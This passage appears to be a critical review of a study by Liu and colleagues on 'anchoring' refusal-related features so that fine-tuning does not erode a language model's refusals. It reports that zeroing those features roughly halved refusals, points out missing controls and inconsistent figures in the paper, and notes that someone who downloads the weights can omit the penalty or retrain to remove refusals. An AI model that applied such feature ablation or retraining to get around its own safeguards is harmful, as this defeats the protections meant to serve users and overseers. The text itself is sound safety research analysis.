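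Liu and colleagues tested the located features on 520 harmful prompts not used to find them. Setting the features to zero in a small Llama model reduced refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The features clearly affect refusals, but the model still refused almost half of the prompts without them. This weakens the paper's mathematical guarantee, which bounds the change in refusals by assuming that they depend mainly on these features.

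The study also doesn't show that anchoring works because of where it is applied. It doesn't test anchoring a random set of features during training, or applying a general penalty for changing the model's behaviour, and either might have preserved refusals too.

The amount of over-refusal is also uncertain. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. At the higher value, it reports only that the model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, which could still be a serious loss of usefulness. It also reports the same unanchored refusal rate, 69.85%, for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. This may be a coincidence, but it is another reason to want an independent replication.

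Anchoring works only if whoever trains the model chooses to use it. A developer can include the drift penalty in each new round of training, but someone who downloads the weights to remove the refusals can leave it out. Liu and colleagues tested only training meant to improve reasoning, so their results do not show how well an anchored model would resist retraining meant to remove its refusals.
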